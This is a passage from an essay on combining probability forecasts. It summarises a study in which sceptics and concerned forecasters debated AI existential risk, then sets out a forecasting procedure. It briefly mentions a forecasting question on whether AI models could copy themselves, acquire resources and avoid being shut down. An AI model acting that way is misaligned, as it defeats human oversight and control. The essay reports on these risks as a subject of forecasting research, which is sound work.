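A feeling that societies change slowly and an extrapolation that assumes progress will continue seem to me more like rival models than considered opinions, which favours a plain average of their probabilities. But giving them equal weight is then a strong assumption, and the choice of weights matters as much as the choice of averaging method. A cluster thinker would limit the influence of the less certain model. With only 20% of the weight on the extrapolation, the plain average falls to 13.6% and the log-odds average to 4.6%.

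Neither method works if the two figures share evidence. The extrapolator may have started from the same 2% and reached 60% by giving the performance curve a likelihood ratio of about 74. The 60% then already includes the intuition, so averaging the log odds counts the intuition twice, which has the same effect as cutting the ratio from 74 to about 9. There may be good reasons for that cut, such as doubt about whether the curve is good evidence about the economy, but the forecaster should lower the ratio openly and explain why. The intuition may also already include the extrapolation, as the surveyed economists' growth forecasts presumably did.

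Averaging can also give evidence too little weight. If two people start at 2% and each independently finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, both arrive at 17%. Their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, which would justify 67%, but either kind of average leaves them at 17%.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

Pooling would matter less if the two sides could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute studied whether they can (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were seriously concerned that it might. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

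Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. All had taken part in the 2022 tournament and given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts the most. They and the organisers came up with about 250, and the participants made quick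 forecasts on 33.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

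Each group could describe the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. The groups agreed about whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The highest probability any sceptic gave to explosive growth by 2070 was 11.2%, and the lowest any concerned participant gave was 15%. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The medians were much closer on a question about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants.

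Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a prediction of rapid catastrophe needed exceptional evidence. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, so they thought a prediction of a peaceful outcome needed defending. They also gave more weight than the sceptics to multi-step theoretical arguments.

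Evidence about the next few years would not have closed the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have reduced a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The median sceptic would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. Under the 1/*x* bound, someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so no question could be expected to move the sceptics by many points.

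The two sides disagreed about whose opinions counted as evidence. One proposed crux was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. Such a drop would have greatly reassured the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their forecasts.

One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* treats the result as strong evidence against the concerned side. The reader says that if an argument can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. This is close to Beckstead's test of convincing a broad coalition, which the concerned group did fail. But superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, so their resistance is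 weaker evidence about AI than it would be about an election. Another reader points out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, while their opponents can cite the record. People may therefore favor long arguments because the position they are defending requires them.

There were also few participants, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed. Small changes of mind seem common in such projects anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with intellectual opponents, found that about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could at least run a study together and see the result.

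A third person who respects both groups still has to combine their forecasts. For growth above 15% by 2070, the plain average of the two medians is 22.5% and the log-odds average is about 11%. Either figure would fall outside one group's range of forecasts or close to its edge.

### A working procedure

A forecaster can start by writing the intuition down as a probability, with a date and a definition that others could check. "A 2% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2040" would work, though this definition may miss transformations that don't show up in economic output.

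The forecaster should then write down where the number came from. If it came from the growth record, that record already includes electrification and the personal computer, so neither is a further reason to lower the number. If it came from years of watching hospitals buy software, it is mostly evidence about adoption and only weak evidence of what AI will be able to do. If the forecaster can't name a source, they should give the number less weight when combining it with anything else.

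The forecaster then lists what would change their mind, with the new probability beside each item. The forecaster in the illustrative table could write the following.

| By 2032 | Chance | New probability of transformation | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks don't saturate | 38% | 0.3% | 0.1 points |
| Benchmarks saturate, productivity doesn't accelerate | 55% | 0.7% | 0.4 points |
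| Benchmarks saturate and productivity accelerates | 7% | 21% | 1.5 points |

The contributions add up to 2%, as they must. If they had added up to 6%, the forecaster would have to change either the 2% or the planned reactions. The list also makes it harder to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Someone who wrote "21%" in 2026 will find it awkward to say in 2032 that faster productivity growth is irrelevant.

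The last step is to check every year whether results keep missing the forecasts in the same direction. About half of all results should be higher than the forecaster's median guess. The chance that eight independent results in a row would all be higher by luck is 1 in 256. AI results are seldom independent, so the true chance is larger, but such a run is still a good reason to raise the next guess by the size of the usual miss. A forecaster who extrapolates trends and has to postpone the same predicted economic boom every year should correct in the opposite direction.

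A small rise in a forecaster's probability after expected news is no cause for concern. The forecaster in the table has a 62% chance of going from 2% to 3% when benchmarks saturate, and will probably fall below 1% afterwards. But someone who has gone from 2% to 4%, then 8%, then 16%, each time on news they had thought likely, should estimate what probability they will give after the next piece of news they expect, and move most of the way there now.
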